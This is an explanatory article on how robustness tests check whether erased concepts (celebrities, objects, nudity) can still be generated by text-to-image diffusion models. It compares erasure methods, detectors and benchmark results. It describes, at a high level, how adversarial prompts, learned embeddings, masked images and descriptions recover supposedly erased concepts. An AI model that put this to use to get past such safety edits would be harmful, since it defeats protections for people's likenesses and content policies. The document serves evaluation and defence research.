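# Testing whether erased concepts can still be generated by text-to-image models

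## Concept erasure and what a robustness test has to show

Concept erasure means editing a trained image generator so that it stops producing something it has learned to draw, such as a particular actor's face, a class of object, or a naked body. The term also covers methods that leave the model unchanged and steer its output while it runs. The generator is called the base model before the edit and the erased model afterward. Research grew quickly in 2023, a year after the release of Stable Diffusion, a generator whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run.

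Developers already had two remedies, both with known weaknesses. They can clean the training data, but Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, point out that training a large model is expensive and that the effects of cleaning are hard to predict, since removing one kind of undesired content can expose another. They can also filter the generator's output. Stable Diffusion has a safety checker that returns a black image when it detects an unsafe picture, but a user who has the code can switch it off. Erasure is attractive because the edit is made to the weights themselves, so it stays in place when the model is distributed.

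The obvious way to check such an edit is to prompt the erased model with the concept's name and inspect the images it generates. In a robustness test, evaluators search for any other way to make the model generate the concept. How broad that search must be depends on what the edit changed inside the model and how much access users will have to it.

### From a prompt to a picture

Most generators in the erasure literature are diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into three parts. A text encoder, typically taken from CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions), turns the prompt into vectors called the text embedding. A network called a U-Net removes the noise, working on a compressed version of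 the picture, called the latent, to save computation. A decoder then expands the finished latent into a full-size image.

In training, developers add known noise to the latents of captioned pictures, and the U-Net learns to predict that noise. Generation starts from a latent that is pure noise. The U-Net predicts the noise, the program subtracts some of it, and the cycle repeats, often for about fifty steps. The same prompt gives a different picture for each new sample of starting noise.

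The prompt influences the image through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies the text embedding by two matrices to produce "keys" and "values", and computes "queries" from the unfinished image. Where a query matches a word's key, the layer adds that word's value to that part of the image, so "horse" affects the region where the horse is forming. Several erasure methods edit only these two matrices, which are a small part of the network.

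The last ingredient is guidance. At every step the U-Net predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = ε(no prompt) + α · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)], with α greater than 1

Here ε is a noise prediction. The first term steers generation towards any plausible picture. The bracketed term steers it towards pictures that fit the prompt, and α sets how strongly.

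### What the edit changes

Most erasure methods that retrain the model use a training objective that *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes as the sum of two penalties. The erasing penalty shrinks as the erased model's prediction for the unwanted concept approaches the base model's prediction for something harmless, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. The other penalty grows as predictions for unrelated prompts drift from what they were before erasure. It protects retention, meaning how well the erased model still produces everything else. Li and colleagues argue that existing methods typically improve either resistance to attack or retention but weaken the other.

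ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only the name of the concept. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keep a frozen copy of the base model as a teacher and train the erased model to answer the concept's name with this prediction:

target = ε₀(no prompt) − η · [ε₀(concept) − ε₀(no prompt)]

The subscript marks the frozen copy and η sets the strength of the edit. This is the guidance formula with a minus sign before the bracket, so the concept's name now steers the image away from the concept instead of towards it. The method has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and its effect is mostly limited to prompts that mention the concept. ESD-u trains all the other layers and acts more broadly, whatever the prompt's wording. Later papers misdescribe ESD-u. *Unified Concept Editing* describes it as training only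 the cross-attention layers, and *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) as training every parameter. A score for "ESD" is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows which layers were trained.

UCE, the method of *Unified Concept Editing*, involves no gradual training. Gandikota and colleagues solve directly for a new version W of each key and value matrix that minimises

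Σ ‖W·c − v*‖² over the erased concepts + Σ ‖W·c − W_old·c‖² over the preserved ones

where c is the embedding of a concept's words and v* is the output to which those words should now lead. For an artist's name, v* is the old output for a word like "art". For nudity it is the old output for an empty prompt. The problem has an exact solution that a computer finds in under a minute, and the rest of the network stays as it was.

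MACE aims to erase many concepts together. It trains a separate LoRA module for each concept, using a pair of small matrices to adjust the output of a frozen layer. This training weakens the attention between the concept's word and the image region where the concept would appear. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) reuse that attention step but let related concepts share a module, because each separate module takes more storage.

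ESD, UCE and MACE make their edits without looking for adversarial inputs, that is, inputs which someone has built to bring the concept back. RECE, Receler, AdvUnlearn and STEREO do look for them:

- RECE is a closed-form edit like UCE, but it works in rounds. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, describe it as repeatedly removing embeddings from which the concept can still regenerate.
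- Receler starts from ESD and adds small eraser modules, which it trains against learned adversarial prompts. A mask marking the concept's place in the picture keeps the change local.
- AdvUnlearn also starts from ESD, and puts an adversarial prompt into the objective where the concept's name used to stand. Its developers tried the edit in several parts of the model and got the most robust result in the text encoder.
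- STEREO first searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model with the help of what the search found.

AEGIS belongs with these four. It also optimises the harmless target, which most other methods fix by hand. This kind of training protects best against inputs similar to those the search found, and it gives no guarantee against other kinds of input, such as a photograph with a masked region.

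All of these methods were developed on the U-Net. Two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, instead use a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and learn by flow matching. *EraseAnything++* (2026) describes this shift. A flow-matching network predicts the direction and speed at which a noisy sample should move towards a finished picture, whereas the older networks predicted the noise in the sample.

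Some erasure methods transfer to Flux better than others. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) leaves ESD out of its Flux experiments, explaining that ESD needs a noise prediction, which Flux does not make. In those experiments, UCE suppressed most target concepts, though a classifier still found some churches and gas pumps. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) reports that EraseAnything, an earlier method for Flux, adapted some diffusion-era methods to the model. The obstacle for ESD may therefore be its formulation more than its underlying idea.

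Methods for the newer generators vary widely. EraseAnything trains LoRA modules, and EraseAnything++ extends the work to Open-Sora, a video generator. *Double Projections* proposes a closed-form edit that takes seconds, and *Differential Vector Erasure* proposes a method that needs no training. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as a reward to maximise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) trains a separate expert to drop each concept, then distils the experts into a single LoRA. However, much of the robustness evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that Lu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used in their tests. It is not yet clear whether that evidence carries over to transformers.

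### Celebrities, objects and explicit content

Tu and colleagues built a benchmark for erasing celebrities, objects and pornographic content from one model at the same time. Developers and researchers erase each for a different reason, and that reason affects what counts as a failure.

With celebrities, the concern is a person's rights over their own likeness. In the ESD work, Gandikota and colleagues cite deepfake pornography and the consent and harassment issues it raises. The target is one identity among all the people the model can draw, and erasure fails if the model produces a picture in which viewers would recognise that person. The edit also has to leave the model's ability to draw other people intact. When Tu and colleagues erased a growing number of celebrities from Stable Diffusion, the model got visibly worse at drawing a "person" of any kind.

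Hardly anyone needs protection from a picture of a French horn. Researchers erase objects because objects make studies comparable: the concept is uncontroversial and standard classifiers already recognise it. Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, generating 500 images per class and counting how often a classifier named the object. Nine of the ten objects that Lu and colleagues used come from the same list, with an airliner in place of the gas pump. Even so, the comparison is looser than it looks, because Lu and colleagues average their scores over those ten objects and three art styles. (Artists' styles were a main target of the early work, partly because artists had gone to court.)

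Explicit content, which here means only adult nudity, is a matter of content policy, and each company decides what its product may show. Prompts that never mention nudity can still produce it, so the ESD team used the broader ESD-u to erase it. They report that their edit removed more nudity than the training-data filter used for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. The comparison is the developers' own, but it suggests that filtering the data left a fair amount of the concept in place.

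### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

Suppose a developer erases the concept "church" from a text-to-image model, then prompts it with that word and gets a picture of a meadow. Lu and colleagues distinguish two changes inside the model that could explain this.

In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt steers the picture, so the word "church" produces something else, though the model may still be able to draw churches. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers the concept's unconditional likelihood, meaning how probable images of churches are under the model when it has no prompt. The prompt still steers the model towards churches, but the model can no longer draw one and produces something similar, perhaps another kind of building.

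In terms of the guidance formula, avoidance changes the bracketed part, which depends on the prompt, while destruction changes the first term, which represents the model's general range of plausible images. A user who types the concept's name sees only the combined result and can't tell which of the two changed.

The developer cannot tell from the meadow whether the model has lost the concept of a church or whether the concept is still there and the word no longer leads to it. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model given a string of random letters still returns a coherent picture of something. A model with no trace of churches would treat the word "church" in much the same way. A clean, unrelated picture is therefore equally likely under both explanations and gives no reason to prefer either.

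Prompting for a concept by name barely distinguishes one erasure method from another. When the testers did this with seven erased models, classifiers found the concept in at most 4.4% of each model's images, which suggests that all seven methods work. But the rates for the same models ranged from 0.6% to 71.2% once the testers fitted a vector to stand in for the concept's name.

Lu and colleagues offer the two mechanisms as conceptual models but say the division is not absolute, because some methods look like removal under one probe (a single test procedure) and like avoidance under another. They also note that it is unclear exactly what should be erased, such as whether a model that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose Edvard Munch's. An edit that destroys a concept also tends to damage related concepts.

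One successful retrieval is enough to establish that the concept was still in the model, provided that the image came from the weights and not from material the tester supplied. Even a hundred failed retrievals are much weaker evidence that the concept was destroyed, because they show only that these particular probes did not find it. That evidence gets stronger only as the probes become more varied and harder to evade with the same trick.

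### The ladder of access

Avoidance is enough if users can only type prompts and no prompt brings the concept back, so erasure doesn't always have to destroy the concept. The first thing to establish about a test is therefore which access paths it assumes, meaning the routes by which someone can reach the concept. Each way of releasing a model opens some paths and closes others, and these release methods can be roughly ordered by how much access they give.

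| Rung | What the person controls | Kind of release | Access paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The words, and the number of tries | Hosted service, such as Midjourney's prompt box | Prompt |
| Prompt and picture | Also an image, part of which the model repaints | Editing tool, such as Generative Fill in Adobe Photoshop | Prompt, input image |
| Running the model | Also the starting noise, the unfinished picture and the text embedding | Downloadable model, such as Stable Diffusion or the open versions of Flux | Prompt, input image, starting noise, learned embedding |
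| Changing the model | Also the weights | The same downloads, with the means to train them further | All of these, and the weights |

At the two lower levels of access, testing is black-box, meaning the tester cannot access the erased model's weights. The operator controls everything around the model and can screen prompts, block finished images or suspend a user who makes a thousand attempts. A test at this level therefore measures the whole service, of which the erased model is one part. An editing tool still gives the tester considerably more opportunity to recover an erased concept. If the middle of a photograph of a church is masked out, the model can infer much of what belongs there from the rest of the image, without any words. An erasure method that only redirects words then has less to act on.

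White-box testing, with access to the weights, starts on the third rung. The tester can now fit a learned embedding, a vector that reproduces a set of reference images and goes into the model in place of a word. The tester can also use latent inversion, which works back from an existing image to the starting noise from which the model would regenerate it. At this level, the user can delete the code for the safety checker. Tu and colleagues observe that the user can also remove erasure methods that steer the model while it runs, which leaves only changes to the weights in force.

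In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote in their abstract that even a user with access to the weights could not circumvent their method, ESD. That same year, according to Lu and colleagues, Pham and colleagues used learned embeddings to bring supposedly erased concepts back. ESD's claim holds against a user who deletes a filter, but not against one who searches for inputs that recover the concept.

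At the highest level of access, the user can train the model further, so a robustness test has to measure how long the erasure lasts during that training. These levels don't cover someone who tampered with the model before the erasure and planted a trigger in it.

Two things complicate interpreting results from the ladder. First, finding an input and using it can require different access. A tester may need the weights to discover an adversarial prompt, but anyone can then type it. A white-box finding can therefore matter to a hosted service if the prompt also works there, which testers can confirm only by trying it on the service.

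The other concerns the base model. In one of Lu and colleagues' probes, the base model starts a picture and the erased model finishes it. Anyone who can do this already has a model that draws the concept and doesn't need the erased one. The same is true of nearly every experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, since the unedited version is free to download. These experiments give evidence of what an erasure method leaves in the weights, but they describe a practical danger only where a developer erases the concept before the first release and keeps the base model private.

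## Deciding whether an image contains the erased concept

Every robustness test produces many images, often thousands, and a program called a detector usually identifies which ones show the erased concept. The main result in most papers is the attack success rate, the share of test images in which the detector finds the concept, so detector errors directly affect this rate.

Sensitivity and specificity describe the detector's errors. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of images with the concept that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of images without the concept that it does not flag. Low sensitivity makes an erasure look more complete than it is, and low specificity makes it look less complete.

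Many papers report a detector's precision, the share of flagged images that contain the concept, instead of its specificity. Precision depends on how common the concept is among the test images. A detector with 99% precision on a set where half the images contain the concept has only 50% precision on a set where one in a hundred does, and the output of an erased model is closer to the second case.

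### Celebrities

Evaluators of celebrity erasure tend to rely on an open-source classifier from the GIF library GIPHY, which can recognize 2,300 famous people. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) used it in a study of planted triggers and counted the erased person as present only if their name was the classifier's top guess. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026), a benchmark that covers 206 concepts, used the same classifier.

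A random guess among 2,300 names would be right about 0.04% of the time. The chance floor, which is the rate at which a detector would report the concept even if the model retained nothing of it, is therefore close to zero for celebrities. It rises if the erased model replaces the person with someone who looks similar. The classifier might also rank a lookalike's name first when viewers would recognise the right person at once, and the image would then be wrongly counted as a successful erasure.

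These tests also cover only famous people, because the detector can identify only those on its list of names. Private people whose photographs ended up in the training data have at least as good a claim to protection.

Braun and colleagues took their celebrities from two lists of 100 people whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 renders with over 90% accuracy. Wei and colleagues sampled 300 names, dropped those the base model could not generate reliably, and picked 50 by hand to balance gender and ethnicity. Some selection is necessary because erasure can't be tested on a face the model could never generate. But selection also favours faces that the classifier recognises well.

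In Wei and colleagues' results, the detector recognised the named celebrity in 89.7% of the base model's images. The remaining 10.3% includes both poor likenesses and detector errors, and the figure doesn't separate them. It also doesn't measure how often the detector misses a recognisable face in an erased model's output, where the edit may have altered the face only partly.

### Objects

Imagenette, the photo collection on which Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE, has ten classes. A classifier limited to those classes must assign every image to one of them, even a picture of an empty meadow. If it spreads unrelated pictures evenly, the erased class gets 10% of them, so complete erasure would give a score of 10%. Real classifiers don't spread their errors evenly. With one that labels most landscapes "church", the score after complete erasure would be far above 10% for churches and near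 zero for cassette players.

A classifier trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes lowers the average floor to 0.1%. Evaluators most often use ResNet-50. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested it on images that included pictures Stable Diffusion had generated with and without the target word in the prompt. On these generated pictures, ResNet-50 hardly ever reported a parachute or a church that wasn't there, but it found only 70% of the parachutes and 76% of the churches. It seems to have missed parachutes because the pictures differed from its training data. It found 98% of parachutes in photos that resembled that data, but 84% in pictures from LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. This explanation doesn't fit churches, because the classifier did slightly better on generated churches than on real ones.

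The floor also depends on what the erased model generates instead. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, UCE redirected "cat" to "animal", while MACE redirected it to "sky". A cat classifier is much more likely to mistake a picture of an animal for a cat than a picture of sky, so differences between the two methods' results partly reflect which substitute each one used.

Open-vocabulary detectors are not limited to a fixed list of classes. GroundingDINO and OWL-ViT take any phrase, find regions of the image that match it, and give each a confidence score. They can find a small church at the edge of a street scene that a single-label classifier would label "bus". However, the evaluator has to choose a confidence threshold, and a search for "church" will give some score to the building that most resembles one, even if the image contains no church. The chance floor can't be calculated, so the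 evaluator has to measure it by running the detector on images known to contain no church. Neither program appears in the detector comparisons by Liu and colleagues or Wei and colleagues, so the error rates of both on this kind of image still need to be measured.

Wei and colleagues checked three other detectors on the output of erased models. They erased four objects (bicycle, backpack, cat and fire hydrant) with ESD, UCE and MACE, sampled 50 images per object and method, and listed the everyday objects in each one by hand. The score is the number of labels shared by the detector and the human list, divided by the number that appear in either.

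| Detector | Base model's images | Erased models' images |
|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder, a classifier that can give several labels to one image | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| CLIP, with a similarity threshold | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| ShareGPT4V, which writes a caption | 1.00 | 0.37 |

An evaluator who chose a detector by its performance on the base model's images would have chosen ShareGPT4V, which performed worst on the erased models' images. Some of the drop in performance may come from the prompts, because the base model's images came only from prompts that named the object, while the erased models' images also came from descriptions. The score also covers every object in the image, so it does not measure how often the detector misses the erased object.

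CLIP's result is far from the 99% accuracy it achieved on generated churches in Liu and colleagues' tests, where it only had to choose between "church" and "bird". It would have had to assign one of those two labels even to an image of a meadow.

### Explicit content

Tests for nudity usually combine the I2P prompt set with the NudeNet detector. I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) contains 4,703 prompts that people wrote for image generators. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), I2P's compilers searched the online gallery Lexica for 26 keywords, took the first 250 prompts for each and removed duplicates. Some evaluators run the whole set, while others run only the 931 prompts labeled "sexual".

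Few of the 4,703 I2P prompts lead to nudity even in an unedited model. Chen and colleagues generated one image per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a majority of three annotators saw nudity in 15.5% of the images, or about 730. Compared with that baseline, an erased model that still scores 3% on the full set has cut nudity by about four fifths, so calling it "97% clean" exaggerates the effect of erasure. Chen and colleagues also found I2P's original labels so inconsistent that they redid them, so any subset that depends on the original labels should be used with care.

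A person must also be able to tell which concept a prompt refers to. Wei and colleagues checked the indirect descriptions in their benchmark by having four native English speakers match each one to a concept from a list of five. They were right 100% of the time for objects, 93% for celebrities, and 79% for short descriptions of unsafe content, a category that includes violence, hate and sexual material.

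NudeNet marks body parts in an image, labels each as covered or exposed, and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1. Evaluators count the exposed parts whose confidence is above some threshold. This count has no fixed maximum, because one image can show several people, each with several exposed parts. *Selective Amnesia* (2023), an early erasure paper, reports that NudeNet found more than 1,000 exposed armpits in 1,000 Stable Diffusion images.

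Armpits can dominate the total. *ScaleErasure* (2026) gives NudeNet's counts on I2P for a generator that builds its pictures at successively finer scales, before and after a UCE edit. Grouped by body part, they come to:

| Exposed parts | Base model | After UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Armpits | 485 | 104 |
| Belly and feet | 226 | 184 |
| Breasts, genitals, buttocks and anus | 331 | 358 |
| Total | 1,042 | 646 |

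The total falls by 38%, but nearly all of that fall comes from armpits, and the count for the parts a nudity policy covers rises by 8%. Whether UCE worked on this model therefore depends on which labels the evaluator adds up. Liu and colleagues count only the labels in the third row. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on steering transformer-based generators, counts all of them, so it classifies even an image of someone walking barefoot on a beach as "inappropriate".

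The count also depends on the threshold, since a lower one catches more nudity but raises more false alarms. *SHIFT* and *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) both set it at 0.6, but they use different versions of NudeNet. A confidence of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in both versions, so a count is hard to interpret unless the paper states both the version and the threshold.

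At the settings Liu and colleagues used, NudeNet had 99.6% precision when it flagged generated images, but it detected only 56.9% of the images that contained nudity. Figures from two other papers roughly agree. In *Selective Amnesia*, NudeNet made 385 detections of breasts, genitals, buttocks and anus in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images for the full I2P set, so it flagged at most 385 images for these body parts. Chen and colleagues' annotators saw nudity in about 730 images from the same model and prompts. This comparison is only a rough check because each team generated its own images and they may have defined nudity differently.

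Safety classifiers are particularly weak on art. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *UnsafeBench*, a set of about 10,000 labelled images, half of them from Lexica, to test these classifiers. NudeNet, which was trained on real photographs, had an F1 score of 0.65 on real sexual images and 0.60 on generated ones (F1 combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1). Many of the images it missed showed nudity in a painterly style or as a grid of small pictures. To check the cause, Qu and colleagues turned correctly classified photographs into oil paintings and grids, and the classifiers' accuracy generally fell as the changes became stronger. The experiment was small, with 17 originals and 153 variants, and also included violent images.

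Evaluators often add Q16, a classifier that uses CLIP to sort images into safe and harmful. *SHIFT*, for example, flags an image if either Q16 or the other detector does. Q16 helps very little with nudity. It caught only 5.8% of the generated nudes in Liu and colleagues' test, and Qu and colleagues don't list sexual content among the things it detects.

### What vision-language and human judges add

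A vision-language model takes an image and a written question, so it can assess the image as a whole, whereas NudeNet detects individual body parts. Chen and colleagues compared a vision-language model with NudeNet, CLIP and a classifier trained for the task, using their annotators' labels as the standard. They chose the vision-language model for its accuracy and because an evaluator can change the target concept by rewriting the question. They ask it whether the image shows a given list of things, and count the image as positive if the probability of "yes" exceeds one half.

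Qu and colleagues found a similar advantage for GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. It scored 0.87 on real sexual images and 0.83 on generated ones, far above NudeNet. But its scores depended on how the question was worded. Across all eleven kinds of unsafe content, GPT-4V scored 0.61 when asked only whether the image was safe, and 0.71 when also given a definition and told to set its own standards aside. Qu and colleagues asked three versions of the question, took a majority vote, and counted refusals as "unsafe". An evaluator who uses such a judge should publish the exact question and the rule for refusals, just as one who uses NudeNet should publish the threshold.

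Human judges can recognise a distorted face or a melted church, and researchers use human labels as the standard for measuring detectors. In *SHIFT*, two annotators looked at 120 images per object without knowing whether the steered or the unsteered model had made them, and recorded whether the object was there. The paper presents this as a check on particular results, not as a full human evaluation.

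People also disagree about what an image shows. When Qu and colleagues labelled their images, agreement between annotators was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also set aside 2,031 of the 7,117 generated images because nobody could sensibly call them safe or unsafe. Some of this disagreement is about policy. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content is still unsafe in an artistic form. Adding annotators won't settle whether a painted nude breaks a company's rules, so the evaluator has to write that rule down before labelling starts.

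### Correcting the rate for detector error

If the evaluator knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity, a little algebra turns the observed rate into an estimate of the true one. The observed rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

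true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.98 flags 4% of an erased model's images, the true share containing the concept is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%. In a batch of 1,000 images, about 26 would contain the concept, and the detector would flag 20 or 21 of them. It would flag 40 images in total, so nearly half the flags would be false alarms.

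The same 4% means something quite different with other detectors. Liu and colleagues do not report specificity, but we can calculate it from their accuracy and recall if we assume that half the test images contained the target. Their precision figures are consistent with that assumption.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if it flags 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.80 | 0.98 | 2.6% |
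| ResNet-50 on parachutes | 0.702 | 0.999 | 5.6% |
| NudeNet on nudity | 0.569 | 0.998 | 6.7% |
| Q16 on nudity | 0.058 | 0.992 | 64% |

The last row shows that the formula can't correct for a detector as weak as Q16. Q16 flags images with nudity only slightly more often than images without it, so the denominator is close to zero and small changes in the flagged rate change the estimate a lot. If Q16 had flagged 3% instead of 4%, the corrected rate would have dropped to 44%.

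The formula can also give a negative answer. If a ten-way classifier has an assumed floor of 10%, its specificity is 0.90, and an observed rate of 4% gives an estimated true rate below zero. The floor for these images is probably lower than the evaluator assumed, and the evaluator should measure it again.

Corrected rates have wider confidence bounds than raw rates because the bounds must also account for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity estimates. An F1 score cannot replace these estimates in the formula because it does not separate misses from false alarms.

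### Measuring the detector on the probe's own images

A detector's sensitivity depends on the images it is given. Liu and colleagues' figures come from the output of an unedited model, and images from a robustness test can look quite different. The edit may have partly suppressed the concept, or the probe may have distorted it. ML-Decoder's drop from 0.97 to 0.68 suggests how much accuracy can fall, though it doesn't isolate the cause.

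Missed images can also distort a comparison between the erased model and the base model. Chen and colleagues, like many others, report the percentage by which unsafe images fall after erasure. The misses cancel out if the detector misses the same share of images from both models and false alarms are rare. In an invented example, an edit halves the number of images with nudity, from 160 to 80, but the detector's sensitivity also drops, from 0.57 on the base model's images to 0.40 on the erased model's. The detector would then find 91 images before the edit and 32 after it, so the reported reduction would be 65% when the true reduction was 50%.

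The detector's specificity also varies between probes. When a tester supplies a partly masked photograph of a church, the detector may react to the unmasked part. Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely too. If the detector's specificity is 0.98, a tester who makes 50 independent attempts and stops at the first flag has a 64% chance of "success" against a model that has no trace of the concept. Running the same probe, with the same number of attempts, on a model that never learned the concept gives the right baseline for that test.

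Some erasure methods include a detector. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has an optional step in which a vision detector checks the generated image, and the method strengthens its edit if the concept is still there. The concept would then survive mainly in images where this detector misses it, so the detector's measured sensitivity would no longer apply if an evaluator also used it to score the method. A different detector or a human has to score the images.

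To measure both error rates, annotators need to label a random sample of each probe's images without seeing the detector's output. Checking only flagged images can reveal false alarms, such as the six images in *Selective Amnesia* that NudeNet wrongly flagged for genitals, but not misses. Misses take a lot of labeling to find when the concept is rare. In the worked example, only about 5 of the 960 unflagged images contain it, so a sample of 100 would probably include one or none. Evaluators can get more positives by running the same probe on the base model, which can still draw the concept. Those images share the probe's distortions but lack those introduced by the erasure, so they may still overestimate the detector's sensitivity.

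## Tests with ordinary prompts: names, synonyms and descriptions

The simplest robustness tests use only language that an ordinary user might type. The tester writes a list of prompts in advance, runs them through the erased model and uses a detector to check the images for the concept. This requires neither access to the model's weights nor a search for prompts that work, so if the concept appears, any user could generate it, even by accident.

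Early evaluations used little more than the concept's name. Newer benchmarks add synonyms, descriptions, broader and narrower terms, and the names of similar things that the model should still be able to draw.

### Naming a concept and describing it

Wei and colleagues presented EMMA at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2026. Its 206 concepts are 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and the seven classes of unsafe content in I2P. They tested ESD, UCE, MACE, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not. Concept Ablation trains the model until its output for a word like "cat" matches its output for a substitute like "animal". Forget-Me-Not trains the model to give no attention to the concept's word. They tested Forget-Me-Not on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the other four methods on version 1.4.

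EMMA has five types of prompt:

- the concept's name in a plain template, such as "a photo of" a given person
- the name fused with another word into a made-up compound
- a synonym or nickname, such as "kitten" for a cat (left out for celebrities and artists, whose names have few synonyms)
- a one-sentence description that avoids the name, so that a dog becomes a loyal companion with a wagging tail
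- a longer version of that description

ChatGPT wrote the synonyms and descriptions, and each prompt produced 30 images. EMMA's published score is the share of images without the concept, but the table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found it.

| Domain and prompt | Base model | Concept Ablation | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, name | 94.3 | 83.5 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
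| Objects, short description | 70.7 | 74.3 | 32.4 | 22.0 | 23.6 |
| Objects, long description | 76.8 | 78.8 | 38.3 | 26.2 | 29.5 |
| Celebrities, name | 89.7 | 29.0 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Celebrities, short description | 4.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Celebrities, long description | 7.5 | 10.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Artists' styles, name | 67.8 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Artists' styles, short description | 18.6 | 13.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
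| Artists' styles, long description | 10.9 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Unsafe content, name | 52.9 | 40.5 | 19.5 | 37.6 | 18.6 |
| Unsafe content, short description | 24.7 | 22.1 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 20.9 |
| Unsafe content, long description | 39.4 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 33.3 | 34.5 |
| Logos, name | 42.7 | 27.3 | 9.9 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| Logos, short description | 20.0 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 13.1 |
| Logos, long description | 15.8 | 17.6 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 10.5 |

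MACE almost eliminated objects when the prompt named them, but they still appeared in 29.5% of the images generated from long descriptions. The base model drew the object from the same descriptions only 76.8% of the time, so MACE cut the rate by about 62%, compared with 98% for names. ESD halved the rate for long descriptions. UCE appears to be the weakest of the three methods on names and the strongest on long descriptions, so a test that used only names would have ranked them misleadingly.

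Rates for synonyms fell in between, at 9.5% for MACE, 17.9% for ESD and 19.9% for UCE. The made-up compounds produced the erased object little more often than its plain name did, and sometimes less often. Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not hardly erased objects. Forget-Me-Not's rate for prompts using the object's name was 94.2%, slightly above the 92.7% of its base model. All the object rates are rough, because the detector agreed with human labels much less often on images from erased models.

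The effect is odder for styles and logos. The base model produces an artist's style much less reliably from a description than from a name, yet after erasure with any of the three stronger methods, descriptions produced the style more often than names did. For MACE, the rate rose from 3.6% with names to 11.6% with short descriptions. This is consistent with an edit that mainly breaks the link between the artist's name and the style.

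### Descriptions the base model can't follow

The strong erasure results in the celebrity rows are mostly due to the base model's failure to draw the right person. Given a short description, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the right person in only 4.0% of images, which leaves an erasure method almost nothing to remove. Wei and colleagues also note that celebrities score well on descriptions by default.

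Their human check, in which four people matched descriptions to concepts, doesn't solve this. Across all five domains, they were right 91% of the time on short descriptions and 93% on long ones, with artists' styles among the hardest at 80%. But they read only 94 descriptions, less than 5% of the benchmark's total, and two of the four wrong options were random concepts. The check also shows only that a person can pick the celebrity from a short list, whereas the model has to produce one particular face from the description alone.

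Concept Ablation's celebrity figures also need care. After erasure, prompts describing the erased person produced that person more often than before (9.3% against 4.0%), and the model drew other celebrities better than the base model did (89.6% against 78.7%). UCE and MACE also improved on other celebrities. Erasing one person is unlikely to improve images of fifteen others, so the cause is probably that the edited models ran with different code. Wei and colleagues mention that Concept Ablation uses more denoising steps and that UCE has its own sampling loop. Small gaps between the base model and an edited one may therefore have nothing to do with erasure.

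One remedy is to screen the prompts first. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) keeps a prompt only if the concept appears in all five images that the base model generates from it, then draws 200 prompts per concept from those that pass. This ensures that the base model can generate the concept from every test prompt. It also discards the vaguer phrasings that real users type, so the result applies only to prompts that reliably produce the concept in the base model.

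EMMA's unsafe-content rows say little about nudity specifically because they average results across seven classes, only one of which is sexual content. Wei and colleagues' printed examples are more direct evidence. After they erased the "sexual" class, both short and long descriptions still produced explicit images, and Concept Ablation produced them even from a prompt about intimacy that was meant to be harmless. These examples are only illustrations and don't show how often this happens.

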